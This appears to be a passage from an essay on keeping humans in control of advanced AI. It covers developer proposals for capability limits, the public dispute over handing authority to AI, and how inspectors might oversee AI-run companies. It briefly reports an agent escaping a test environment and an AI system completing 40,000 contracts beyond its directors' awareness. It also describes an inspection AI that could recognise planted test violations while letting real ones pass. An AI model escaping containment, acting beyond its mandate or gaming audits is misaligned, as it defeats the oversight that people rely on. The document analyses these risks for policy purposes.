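Some developers are asking for limits on themselves. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, argues that developers should keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. As Pachocki proposed, developers would need enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even perfectly aligned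 AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

A developer would lose fewer customers by pausing if shared limits made its rivals pause too. In September, when one of its agents got out of a test environment, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, which it says came "at a real competitive cost". But *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the company's proposal for shared limits names no first limit, inspector or penalty, so for now a developer would lose nothing by ignoring it.

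OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A score of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. A developer could stay within a limit on perplexity and still make its system more powerful, for example by running a thousand more copies or giving each one a bank account.

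Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published his own proposals the same month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wants laws that require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside AI companies, and that limit how fast AI may improve itself. Congress may be slow to pass them. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had already complained that AI can change beyond recognition in the years Congress takes to act.

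Amodei also describes a way to reward caution without a law. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and he calls the result a "race to the top". This gives rivals an incentive to be cautious while they compete for scarce researchers. The incentive would fade once AI did most of the research, as would the threat of a strike. Amodei also admits that the method works best for the leading company, which speeds up the field by leading it.

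Countries are harder to hold to rules than companies. Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while restricting exports to it, and he welcomes a hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents. Both may keep using a hotline because they give up almost nothing by doing so, but it doesn't slow either country's AI development.

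### The dispute over handing control to AI

On 25 November, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman had said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future", and at a conference that month he had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Neither named Anthropic in the remarks Mills quoted.

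Mills also collected Amodei's earlier statements. In February, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that Mills's article had confused letting AI govern society with letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" for talking about human control without changing what they built (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Axios, which published the article, stood by it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief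 denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he hadn't addressed his earlier remarks.

Amodei, Wang and Altman all say people should stay in charge, and all three work for companies that sell AI to do more of people's work. Amodei's distinction between governing and finishing tasks is fair, but it doesn't settle how many tasks are too many, and neither do Wang's and Altman's remarks. The parcel company's system made no attempt to govern, but it finished 40,000 contracts and the directors lost track.

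Developers' beliefs about one another may matter more than their promises. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, describes a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will replace people as the main force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share this view because they think the change is inevitable, not because they think it is good. A developer that believes this will see little point in holding back, since it would expect to lose business and change nothing. If rivals could see one another obeying a limit, that excuse would be weaker.

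### When AI systems work for the enforcers

Suppose a state has ten inspectors for 10,000 AI-run companies. They will soon use an AI system to read the records and tell them which companies to visit. The inspectors are then in the same position as the parcel company's directors. If their system comes from the same developer as the companies' systems, it may share their faults, and the developer would have little reason to look for those faults.

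The state could buy its inspection system from a rival developer and pay a bonus for each violation that people confirmed. It could also plant violations to test the system. If it planted 20 a year, a system that overlooked one violation in five would have only about a 1% chance of finding them all. But a system that could recognise the planted violations would pass the test and might still let real ones through.

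Some measures need less judgement from the enforcer than others. A simple program can check an A-corp's certificate, and a physical switch cuts the power regardless of what the AI system has told the regulator. A liability case over a complicated failure is much more vulnerable, because the judge may depend on AI systems to explain what other AI systems did. Similarly, shareholders with switches can stop the vans, but they may never learn that they should if everything they read about the company comes from its AI system.

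Somebody therefore has to be able to investigate without relying on AI. Two hundred human investigators at $200,000 each would cost $40 million a year. The parcel company couldn't afford that for long unless its rivals paid it too, but a government wouldn't lose customers to a cheaper rival. It could keep the investigators for as long as voters were willing to pay for them, provided the investigators still had real cases to work on and learn from.
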